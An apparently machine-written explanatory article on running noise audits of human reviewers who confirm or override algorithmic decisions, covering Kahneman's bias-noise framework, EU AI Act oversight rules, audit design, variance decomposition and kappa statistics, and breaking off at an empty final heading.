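# Noise audits of consistency among human reviewers of automated decisions

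## Human review of automated decisions and the question of consistency

A noise audit measures how much people's judgements differ by having several people judge the same cases independently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed the idea with several co-authors, and *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) brought it to a wide readership. Most of the book's examples are people who decide without a machine, such as doctors, judges and food inspectors. An organisation can apply the same method to people who check an algorithm's decisions. These reviewers are employed to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but if two of them read the same file and one upholds the decision while the other reverses it, it is unclear what either has added.

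### How the review works

A benefits office might use an algorithm to look for claims it should stop paying. The algorithm computes a score for each claim from recorded data (declared income, household size, past payments). When the score passes a threshold, the software marks the claim and recommends suspension. The claim is now a flagged case, meaning one that an algorithm has scored, decided or marked and that a person must then review. A queue sends it to whichever reviewer is free. She opens the file, sees the recommendation beside it, and either confirms, which stops the payment, or overrides, which lets it continue. An override is any decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, whether the result is milder or harsher.

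The reviewer often has private information, meaning facts that the algorithm lacks. For example, a claimant's letter may explain a gap in earnings when the database records only the gap. Such information is a large part of the case for paying a person to review decisions at all.

Claims are assigned to reviewers almost by chance. In *Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article that shares its title with the later book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) list other professionals who receive their cases arbitrarily, including emergency-room physicians and loan underwriters. Their employers expect them to treat identical cases alike. In the benefits office, one reviewer decides the claim and the file closes, so nobody learns what a colleague would have decided.

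### Why the law asks for a human reviewer

*AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, says the main reason for regulating AI systems is that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. For systems that the law classes as high-risk, the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

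These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 if they were on the market before the duties begin. Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

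Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance looks at how much a system actually influences an employment decision, and that giving a human the formal last word will not necessarily take the system out of the high-risk class. This approach is sensible because reviewers can slide into deference, following the algorithm's recommendation without judging the case independently. Article 14 calls this danger automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on that provision, doubts that this goes far enough, since the law focuses on the companies that supply the systems and does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. Practitioners also have concerns about oversight, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the complaint that too many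 people treat it as a panacea.

Article 14 does not require two reviewers of the same case to reach the same decision. The closest it comes is a rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. An organisation that kept both people's answers, including those where the second person rejected the match, would have the data for a small noise audit.

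### Noise and bias

*Noise* explains the difference between bias and noise with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy. In decisions, bias is error in the same direction on average, and noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Either can exist without the other. For example, if every reviewer in the benefits office lifts the suspension whenever the claimant's letter is well written, and good writing has nothing to do with entitlement, the office has a bias but no noise on those cases.

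Kahneman counts bias and noise equally as sources of inaccuracy. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, he told Nesterak that overall error, measured as the average squared error, is the sum of squared bias and squared noise. An observer can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman, but noise is a property of a set of judgements and can't be identified in any one of them. An office that collects only one judgement per case has no such set to examine.

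Under this definition, variation is noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman grants that nobody wants film reviewers to be identical, and that a team of people with diverse expertise should reflect different sides of a problem. He reserves the term mainly for an organisation that makes judgements and wants to speak with one voice. A benefits office plausibly fits that description. But an audit measures only variation, and calling that variation noise also requires deciding that the organisation would be better off without it.

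### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman and his co-authors classify noise by its source. Level noise arises because people differ in their overall severity or generosity. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gave Sperling-Magro and Fusaro the example of annual appraisals, in which some managers give higher ratings on average than others, whoever they are rating. Among reviewers of flagged cases, level noise arises because some override more often overall than others.

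Pattern noise is less visible and arises from stable differences in how people think particular cases should be treated. In their own summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges who rank the same ten offenders from most to least deserving of punishment. Judge A is generally tough but softer on certain offences, while Judge B is generally lenient but less lenient than A when the victim was especially vulnerable or the offender has committed the offence before. Their rankings will differ even after accounting for A's greater severity. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many settings.

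Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. Econlib gives the example of a baseball umpire who might call the same pitch a ball one time and a strike another.

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers, A and B, see the same ten flagged cases. If A overrides six and B overrides two, some of their disagreement is level noise, which a manager could spot from their override rates alone. If each overrides four, the rates match and the manager sees nothing wrong. But if A overrides cases 1 to 4 and B overrides cases 4 to 7, they disagree on six of the ten cases. This could be pattern noise or occasion noise, depending on what they do when they see the cases again. If A overrides cases 1 to 4 again, the difference is stable and is pattern noise. If A overrides a different four, much of it is occasion noise. An audit can separate the two only by showing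 reviewers some cases twice without their recognising them.

### What counts as the same case

All of these definitions depend on the phrase "the same case", which for an audit means an identical file. Kahneman gave The Conversation an example from fingerprint analysis. If an analyst sees only the print and calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, the difference is noise. If she changes her mind because somebody has told her about ballistics evidence, Kahneman calls the change bias. In a benefits office, a new fact might just as well improve the decision. Either way, the two judgements rest on different information, so comparing them no longer measures noise.

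Cases involving similar people can differ in ways that affect the decision. As one example, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences to people who have committed the same crime. An audit needs a closer comparison, because two people guilty of the same crime may have different records, and differences in their files may explain the different sentences. Similarly, when two claimants have the same risk score, a reviewer who overrides one decision and confirms the other may have read something in the files that the score leaves out.

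Two reviewers sometimes receive identical files in ordinary work, usually by mistake. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a global financial services firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. A noise audit makes this comparison deliberately. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro about an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value a company from the same set of accounts. The valuations of any two analysts differed by 44 percent on average, although the analysts were supposed to apply the same methods. Kahneman's interest began with a similar surprise about insurance underwriters.

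For flagged cases, the identical file has to include the algorithm's recommendation, shown in the same way, because seeing it may change a reviewer's decision. The strict definition also limits what an audit can measure. In live work, a reviewer may telephone the claimant or ask for a missing document, and so gain private information that no colleague has. An audit on fixed files excludes this and keeps only the private information in the file itself, such as a letter that the algorithm did not read. Low agreement on fixed files is therefore evidence about how people read files, and somewhat weaker evidence about how they do the whole job.

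Even when reviewers read identical files, their disagreement may come from the rules they apply rather than from the reviewers themselves. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) had two people screen the same research papers for a literature review against one written list of criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. The researchers attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in applying the criteria to borderline studies. This is a small case from another line of work, and the explanation is the researchers' own, but the same ambiguity could arise wherever reviewers apply general rules. When the rules permit more than one outcome, two careful people can follow them and still reach different decisions.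 The share of such cases in a caseload is its indeterminacy.

### Repeatable and predictive overrides

An override can "carry information" in two senses. It can be repeatable, meaning that another reviewer with the same file would also make it, because it depends on the case rather than on the reviewer. It can also be predictive, meaning that it matches the correct answer or a later outcome, such as whether a defendant released on bail returns to court. A noise audit measures repeatability. Kahneman told Nesterak that the auditor does not have to know the correct answer, because only the variability of the judgements is at issue. This makes audits feasible in fields where the correct answer arrives years later or never, but it also means that an audit alone cannot establish that overrides are right.

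Reviewers' overrides can be correct but inconsistent, or consistent but wrong. In one hypothetical office, an algorithm flags 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly. Ten of the errors come from misrecorded income and ten from misread medical evidence. Half of the office's many reviewers trained in accounting, and each overrides exactly the ten income errors. The other half trained in nursing, and each overrides exactly the ten medical errors. Every override is correct, yet a second reviewer chosen at random would repeat a given override only about half the time. In a second office, every reviewer overrides the same ten correctly flagged cases because the letters are well written, so the reviewers agree perfectly even though every override is wrong.

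Researchers who rely on human judges in other fields run into the second problem too. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a paper on software testing, two doctoral students independently classified 300 test inputs. The paper cautions that their agreement does not establish that a shared interpretation is correct, so the follow-up check covered the 25 cases on which the students disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed.

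Whether a reviewer's overrides are repeatable is still related to whether they predict outcomes. A reviewer who overrides by tossing a coin will produce overrides that neither repeat nor predict, and an audit would identify her without outcome data. The dispute about noise audits of human review is over how much repeatability bears on prediction in less extreme cases. One view is that inconsistency is error, since when two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, as Sibony puts it, at least one of them must be wrong. Another is that reviewers may differ for good reasons, because they bring different knowledge to the file or because the rules allow more than one outcome. A third is that agreement sets only an upper limit on prediction, so overrides that hardly ever repeat can predict little, but perfect repeatability doesn't guarantee that they predict anything.

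## How to run and calculate a noise audit of overrides

A noise audit of overrides produces a table with one row per judgement, recording the case, the reviewer, the date and the answer (confirm or override). Every figure the auditor reports comes from comparing rows, either for two reviewers on the same case or for one reviewer on the same case at two dates. Most of the work is in the design, because the auditor can't calculate around comparisons that weren't collected.

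Kahneman told Nesterak that everyone in an audit should answer the same very precise question about a realistic problem. Whether to confirm or override a decision is a very precise question.

### Choosing the cases

The auditor first draws a random sample from the log of recent flagged cases. In the two financial services organisations that Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues audited, managers instead constructed several realistic case files. A random sample is better for overrides because the results apply to the whole caseload. Managers who choose cases by hand may well choose memorable ones, on which people probably disagree more than usual.

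A simple random sample works badly when overrides are rare. If an office overrides 5 percent of flagged cases, a sample of 60 will contain about three overrides. The auditor can instead sample some groups of cases more heavily and correct for it with weights. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit of decisions by clinical AI systems. They drew extra material from the cases that an automated judge had marked as unsafe or unacceptable, then weighted each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. An office could sample one in two of its overridden cases and one in twenty of its confirmed ones, then count each sampled override as two cases and each sampled confirmation as twenty.

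Ideally every reviewer judges every case, which statisticians call a crossed design. This is hard when cases are complex. The larger of the two audits by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues had about 70 professionals and six cases, but each person judged only two to four of the cases, which took about half a day. Flagged cases usually take less time, so an audit can include dozens. If that is still too much work, rotating groups of reviewers can divide the cases among themselves. Chen and colleagues put their ten annotators into overlapping groups of three and changed the groups from block to block.

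### Freezing the file and the recommendation

The auditor saves each file as it stood when the algorithm flagged the case, together with the score, the recommendation and any explanation shown on the screen. The auditor then removes the original reviewer's decision and notes. Everyone reviews this saved copy instead of querying the live system.

Saving the output matters little with a simple scoring formula, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues regard this consistency as the key advantage of algorithms. But many newer systems use language models, which generate text from patterns learned in large collections of writing and can give different answers to an identical question.

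In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 hard legal questions about which of two parties should win. They put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, set to zero. Claude 3.5 named both parties at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. These models date from 2024. The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split, so an ordinary caseload would probably produce fewer reversals. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposed answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

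Later models vary too, and on more routine material. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 judge the urgency of 50 invented notes of patients' telephone calls ten times each. The answer changed at least once for 20 percent of the notes, and for 26 percent when the model could search the web. It changed for 6 percent in the researchers' own product, where the model only answers set questions from nurses' guidelines and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation.

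Fixing the version of the model doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge which of two written answers was better, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Over ten runs, the rate at which verdicts changed ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 percent depending on the model. For the main model, the rate was about 40 percent on the items whose verdict changed at least once, so the instability was concentrated in the close calls, which are presumably also where an office most needs its reviewers. Ayyagari suspects that the changes come from rounding differences and the way cloud services divide up the computation, but did not test this.

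Some of these percentages measure different things. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and repeated the exercise five times without changing anything. Two runs differed on 2.78 percent of the labels on average, while 5.42 percent of the questions changed label at least once. More runs give a case more chances to change, so the 20 percent that Janiszewski and colleagues found over ten runs overstates how often two reviewers would see different recommendations.

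Even a small rate of inconsistent recommendations would distort an audit, because a decision counts as an override only if it departs from the recommendation. Suppose the live system recommends suspending a claimant's payment on one reviewer's screen and continuing it on another's. If both reviewers suspend the payment, they have made the same decision, but the table records one confirmation and one override. If both follow the recommendation they see, the table records two confirmations, although the claimant's payment depended on which recommendation appeared. In both cases, the auditor would mistake an effect of the system's inconsistency for a fact about the reviewers.

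The system's set-up can also change which cases reach a reviewer. Yorke tried a hypothetical rule that sends an output to a person if its score is below 0.99. Across eight reasonable set-ups of the same model, the rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of outputs. Some of this range may be an artefact, since in some set-ups the procedure may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. An auditor should still record the settings that produced the sample, because a different set-up could have flagged different cases.

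Saving the output at once also protects the audit if the model is later retired. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of a Gemini model, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study. An audit with a second round some weeks later can't rely on recreating the first round's recommendations.

Freezing the system's recommendations removes their variation from the audit, but that variation can still affect claimants in the live system. The auditor can measure it separately by running the system several times on each saved file and counting how often two runs produce different recommendations.

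### Judging alone and judging again

Each reviewer works without seeing anyone else's answer. By contrast, in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a study of how language models handle conflicting documents, the second reviewer saw the entire first review and could accept, edit or reject it. In three batches totaling 343 records, the second reviewers accepted every one. The first reviews may all have been good, but the second reviewers could have produced the same result by barely looking. The paper therefore treats its agreement figures as a measure of verification.

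Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues also ran the exercise on a single day so that word could not spread, and did not tell participants that the study concerned reliability. An audit of overrides can add a random order of cases for each reviewer and a form that locks after submission. Reviewers should also work at their normal pace, although even then paper files may not resemble live work.

After a delay, each reviewer sees some of the cases again, mixed in with new ones, so the auditor can separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Occasion noise can be large. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average. In another, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was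 only 0.61, where a perfect correlation would be 1.

If the delay before reviewers see a case again is too short, they may recognise it and repeat their earlier answer from memory, which makes occasion noise look too small and pattern noise too large. If the delay is very long, the office may have changed its guidance in the meantime, and reviewers who correctly followed the change will look inconsistent. A few weeks is a reasonable starting point for an office whose reviewers handle many similar files.

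### A second arm without the recommendation

Reviewers may agree closely only because they all defer to the algorithm. If they confirm every recommendation, the audit finds no noise. To check for this, the auditor runs a second arm in which reviewers see the same files without the score and recommendation.

Reviewers in this arm don't see the recommendation, so they can't override it. They decide whether the payment should stop, and the auditor codes any decision that differs from the hidden recommendation as an override. The fairest design gives each reviewer a random half of the cases with the recommendation and the other half without it, and never the same case both ways, so that a strict reviewer affects both arms equally. The audit should also include a few unflagged cases, because a reviewer who knows that the algorithm flagged every file already knows part of its output.

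Suppose two reviewers disagree on 10 percent of cases when they see the recommendation and on 30 percent when they don't. The recommendation has clearly made their decisions more alike. The reviewers may be deferring to the algorithm, or they may have weighed its recommendations and rightly agreed because the recommendations are good. The second arm measures how much the recommendation influences reviewers, but not whether it improves their decisions.

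### Asking managers what they expect

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor asks managers a question such as "If two of your reviewers each decided the same 100 flagged cases, on how many would they differ?" and records their answers. No statistic can determine how much disagreement an office should tolerate, but these predictions give managers a standard of their own to compare with the result. Recording them also prevents managers from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

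In the organisations that Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues audited, executives expected differences of 5 to 10 percent. The auditors measured the gap between two people's valuations as a percentage of their average, so that valuations of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50 percent. The average gap was 48 percent in one organisation and 60 percent in the other. Staff with at least five years in the job did no better, at 46 and 62 percent. These percentages measure the gap between two sums of money, so they can't be used to forecast inconsistency in decisions to confirm or override. Managers may well be surprised by an audit of overrides too, since the researchers explain the surprise by people's confidence in their own judgement and respect for their colleagues'. The executives still accepted the findings, which the researchers attribute to the executives having owned the study from the start.

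### Splitting the variance

For the calculation, each override becomes a 1 and each confirmation a 0. If reviewers override a fraction *p* of cases, the variance of these numbers is *p* × (1 − *p*). The auditor divides this total into four parts:

total variance = case + level + pattern + occasion

Case variance, the shared signal, is large when nearly all reviewers override some cases and hardly any override others. The other three parts are level, pattern and occasion noise, each expressed as a variance.

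The usual formula for noise differs slightly from the four-way split. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on radiation oncology, defines squared system noise as the sum of squared level noise and squared pattern noise, and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. In the four-way split, pattern means only the lasting part, which the Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a summary of the procedure in the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, calls "stable pattern noise". The usual formula leaves out case variance because it isn't noise, but an audit of overrides needs it to measure how much reviewers have in common.

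Psychologists developed this kind of analysis, called generalizability theory, for tests and ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites work on it by Cronbach and colleagues from 1972. The theory treats a score as a sample from the scores that other raters on other days might have given, and estimates how much each source of variation contributes. It has two measures of reliability, both of which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines as the variance between the people rated divided by that variance plus error. The relative coefficient counts only errors that could change the ranking of those people, while the absolute coefficient also counts differences in the raters' overall severity.

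For flagged cases, the absolute coefficient is the right one. A claimant gets whichever reviewer is free, so it matters to her whether that reviewer is strict. Reliability is therefore:

reliability = case / (case + level + pattern + occasion)

Disagreement rates provide a simple way to find the four parts. When two judgements are coded as 0 or 1, the square of their difference is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average squared difference is therefore the same as the rate of disagreement. It also equals twice the variance that the two judgements do not share. One reviewer's two judgements of the same case share everything except occasion variance, while two reviewers' judgements of it share only case variance:

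disagreement with oneself = 2 × occasion

disagreement between two reviewers = 2 × (level + pattern + occasion)

The auditor can now calculate the components of the total variance. Half the rate at which reviewers contradict themselves gives the occasion variance, and the spread of their override rates gives the level variance. Half the rate at which reviewers disagree with each other, minus the occasion and level variances, gives the pattern variance. The rest of the total is case variance.

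In small samples, reviewers' override rates will vary a little by chance even if all of them are equally strict, so the raw spread exaggerates level noise. Statistical software corrects for this. The correction occasionally produces a negative variance estimate, which analysts usually report as zero.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical office with many reviewers, half override 10 percent of flagged cases and half override 30 percent. The average is 20 percent, so the total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Every reviewer's rate is 10 percentage points from the average, so the level variance is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Suppose the audit divides the remaining 0.15 as follows.

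| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.04 | 25% |
| Level | 0.01 | 6% |
| Pattern | 0.06 | 38% |
| Occasion | 0.05 | 31% |

The inconsistency rate, the share of cases on which two reviewers chosen at random disagree, is 2 × (0.01 + 0.06 + 0.05) = 0.24, or 24 percent. One reviewer who sees the same cases twice disagrees with himself on 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent of them.

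Across 100 cases, two randomly paired reviewers override an average of 20 each and disagree on 24. On average, each reviewer is the only one to override 12 of those 24. The second reviewer therefore repeats 8 of the first reviewer's 20 overrides, or 40 percent. That is twice the 20 percent expected if the second reviewer's decisions had nothing to do with the case. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees his own overrides again repeats 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.

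Reliability is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. The repeat rate gives the same result, because 40 percent is a quarter of the way from the 20 percent expected by chance to 100 percent.

In a simple caseload with these properties, 60 percent of reviewers override in a contentious fifth of the cases, and 10 percent override in the rest. The average override rate is again 20 percent. Two random reviewers disagree on 48 percent of the contentious cases and 18 percent of the others, or 24 percent overall. The reviewers are responding to something in the files, but a claimant with a contentious case still has close to an even chance of either result.

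Each part of the noise counts twice, so the 24 points of disagreement consist of 2 points from level noise, 12 from pattern noise and 10 from occasion noise. Level noise, the difference between reviewers who override 10 percent of decisions and those who override 30 percent, therefore accounts for a twelfth of the disagreement. A manager who looked only at override rates might reasonably take it for the main problem.

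The other coefficient from generalizability theory leaves out the level variance and gives 0.04 / 0.15, or about 0.27. By the same theory, if three reviewers decided each case independently, the noise in the share who override would fall from 0.12 to 0.04, and the reliability of that share would rise to 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.50.

An audit needs enough cases because disagreement varies from case to case, and a small sample may happen to contain too many contentious ones. In the same example, the estimate of 24 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points either way with 50 cases and many reviewers, but about 12 points with four cases. An audit of four cases could hardly distinguish a fairly consistent office from one where reviewers decide at random.

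### Cohen's kappa and rare overrides

The reviewers in the worked example agree on 76 percent of cases, which sounds respectable. But two people who each override 20 percent of cases at random would both override 4 percent and both confirm 64 percent, and so would agree on 68 percent. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, the same as the reliability. The two are equal when the pairs are drawn at random from one group. For a particular pair of reviewers, Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each person's own override rate, so it can differ slightly from the reliability. Fleiss' kappa can be used with any number of reviewers.

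Kappa falls when overrides are rare, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. Throughout the following table, two reviewers agree on 90 percent of cases and have the same override rate as each other.

| Override rate | Chance agreement | Kappa | Overrides that the other reviewer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

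In the bottom row, the two reviewers each override 5 percent of cases, but never the same case. They agree on 90 percent of cases only because both confirm nearly everything. The low kappa is therefore appropriate, and an office that reported only the 90 percent agreement would mislead its managers.

Kappa depends on the share of flagged cases that deserve an override, even when reviewers' error rates stay the same. Suppose each reviewer overrides 80 percent of the cases that deserve it and, by mistake, 5 percent of those that don't, and that reviewers make their errors independently. If half of the flagged cases deserve an override, two reviewers agree on 79 percent and kappa is 0.58. If only 5 percent deserve one, the same reviewers agree on 89 percent but kappa drops to 0.33. When few cases deserve an override, the cases differ less from each other, so the same error rates account for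 more of the variance. An office can't conclude from a lower kappa that its reviewers are worse than another office's unless the two have similar override rates.

When rejections are rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. For *RSI-Prime* (2026), a study of training AI models to train other models, two annotators independently checked whether 400 recorded decisions were faithful to their sources. They agreed on all but two records (99.5 percent), yet kappa was 0.831. Rejections were very rare, as the project accepted 98.75 percent of the records after a third person settled the disagreements. If the annotators had rejected about half of the records, the same two disagreements would have left kappa at 0.99.

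For these reasons, an audit should report the override rate and the inconsistency rate alongside kappa. The share of overrides that a second reviewer repeats is also worth reporting, because a manager can understand it without knowing statistics.

### The nearest published evidence

No published audit appears to have given several reviewers the same flagged cases from a live system and counted their overrides. Some organisations may have run one and kept the results private. The closest substitute is a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, who asked ten annotators with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 AI errors.

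The systems worked through the records of real heart patients stage by stage, recommending tests and treatments using only the information available at each point. For each patient, the researchers took the first recommendation that an automated check marked as a failure. The annotators, who knew the patient's final diagnosis, separately recorded whether the recommendation contained an error that needed correcting, how harmful it could have been, and whether it was clinically acceptable. This produced 500 ratings.

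Agreement was low on every question. Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 on whether there was an error, 0.16 on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe, and 0.04 on whether the recommendation was unacceptable. With ten annotators per case, these values are roughly reliabilities, so the first is close to the 0.25 in the invented office.

The study measured ratings of error, harm and acceptability, not overrides. Reviewers did not have to confirm or reverse a recommendation, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The error ratings are the closest to overrides, since a reviewer who sees an error that needs correcting would presumably depart from the recommendation. Rating harm is more speculative, and the researchers note that clinicians weigh omissions and thresholds differently.

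The choice of cases probably also lowered the figures. All 50 had already failed an automated check, so they varied less than a normal run of recommendations would, which left fewer differences between cases for the annotators to agree about. An audit of flagged cases would have the same problem, because an algorithm has selected those too. The figure of 0.04 may also partly reflect an uneven split between ratings of acceptable and unacceptable, because kappa falls when overrides are rare.

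Agreement also varied widely with the question asked. In the main part of the study, three annotators rated each decision, and Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha was 0.63 for whether a system's final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.23 for the level of potential harm. Both sets of ratings came from the same pool of ten annotators, so agreement seems to have depended heavily on whether they had something definite to check the answer against, in this case a documented diagnosis.

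## The view that inconsistency is error

If two reviewers read the same file and one stops the claimant's payment while the other continues it, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would say the office has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which reviewer made it. On this view, a high inconsistency rate counts against the overrides themselves. Supporters argue partly from arithmetic and partly from fairness, and they cite evidence that simple rules often do better than the experts who depart from them.

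### The error equation

Suppose several people estimate the same quantity. Bias is the average amount by which they miss the true value, and noise is the spread of their misses around that average, measured as a standard deviation. If an analyst squares every miss and takes the average, the result always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For example, two reviewers in one office calculate how much the office owes a claimant. The correct sum is $1,000, but one reviewer arrives at $700 and the other at $1,300. Their bias is zero and their noise is 300, so the mean squared error is 90,000. In a second office, both reviewers arrive at $1,300. The bias is 300 and the noise is zero, so the mean squared error is again 90,000. In a third office, the reviewers arrive at $1,100 and $1,500. The bias is 300 and the noise is 200, so the mean squared error is 90,000 + 40,000 =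 130,000. If the third office got both reviewers to agree on $1,300, its error would fall by 40,000, but it would still be overpaying by $300 without knowing it.

In the Contagious interview *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman points out that people who discuss error usually think only of bias.

The equation also works for decisions to confirm or override. A wrong decision has a squared error of 1 and a right one has a squared error of 0, so the mean squared error is the share of decisions that are wrong. Averaged over all the cases, squared noise is half the inconsistency rate. In the worked example above, two reviewers disagreed on 24 percent of cases, so at least 12 percent of all decisions in that office must be wrong. Counting gives the same figure. Suppose two reviewers each decide 100 cases and disagree on 24. If each case has one right answer,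 one of them is wrong in each of those 24 cases, so at least 24 of their 200 decisions are wrong. An auditor can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without knowing the right answer to any case.

Making the reviewers consistent won't necessarily remove those errors. When reviewers set sums of money, an office can bring their figures closer together without changing the average. But if a decision has only two possible answers, reviewers can be consistent only by all giving the same one. Suppose 40 percent of reviewers would override a particular decision, and overriding is correct. Then 60 percent get the case wrong (0.36 from squared bias and 0.24 from squared noise). If the office trains everyone to follow the majority, the noise disappears and every reviewer gets it wrong. If 60 percent had favoured the override, the same training would have removed every error.

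Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues concede that when judgements are biased, noise can make some of them correct by luck, but reply that no organisation would rely on luck. This is a fair answer if the 40 percent are guessing, but less convincing if they have noticed something in the file that the others missed.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

Sibony argues in the Contagious interview that noise does harm even though it averages out to zero over many cases. He imagines doctors who diagnose the correct number of diseases but treat healthy people and miss sick ones.

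The same thing can happen with overrides. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and reviewers override 20 at random. The override rate is exactly right, but on average the reviewers correct only 4 of the 20 wrong flags. The other 16 wrongly flagged claimants lose money the office owes them, while 16 people keep payments they aren't entitled to. Those payments don't compensate the claimants who lost money. Averaging reduces noise only when several people judge the same case and the office combines their answers.

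Another objection to inconsistency is that it is unfair. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) give the example of the patent office in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book. The chance of getting a patent depends significantly on which examiner receives the application, which they call troublesome for equity. The applicant didn't choose the examiner, and nothing about the invention explains why one examiner would grant the patent and another would refuse it. A claimant whose payment depends on which reviewer is free could make the same complaint. She wouldn't have to prove that her reviewer was wrong, only that another reviewer would have decided differently for no reason connected with her claim.

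### The insurance audit

The best-known noise audit was a private consultancy exercise. Kahneman told Contagious that he was advising a large insurance company when he had the idea of asking many of its underwriters, who price policies, to put a dollar value on the same realistic cases. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate payouts, did the same with a set of claims. The measure was again the gap between two people's figures as a percentage of their average. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, gives the example of two underwriters who set annual premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, a difference of 55 percent.

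*How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book, also reports a median difference of 55 percent between underwriters, and 43 percent between claims adjusters. The company's executives had expected about 10 percent. A group of 828 senior executives from various industries also gave a median answer of 10 percent when asked how much expert judgements would vary.

An insurer loses business when its quote is too high and probably loses money when its quote is too low. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues made a more systematic estimate at one of the organisations they audited. They asked executives what it would cost the firm to assess a case at $115,000, or at $85,000, when the best figure was $100,000. The answers implied a total cost in the billions over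 a year's assessments.

The insurance audit has never had the scrutiny that a published experiment receives. Kahneman and his co-authors have not named the company or released the case files and individual judgements. Outsiders can't recalculate the medians, check that the cases were typical or work out how much of the disagreement was level noise, so they have to take the exact percentages on trust. It also isn't clear how this audit relates to the two that Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues described in 2016, which found average differences of 48 and 60 percent. The data may be the same, since a few very large gaps would pull an average above the median, but the 2016 article describes two organisations and the book describes one company.

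### Judges who sentenced the same offenders

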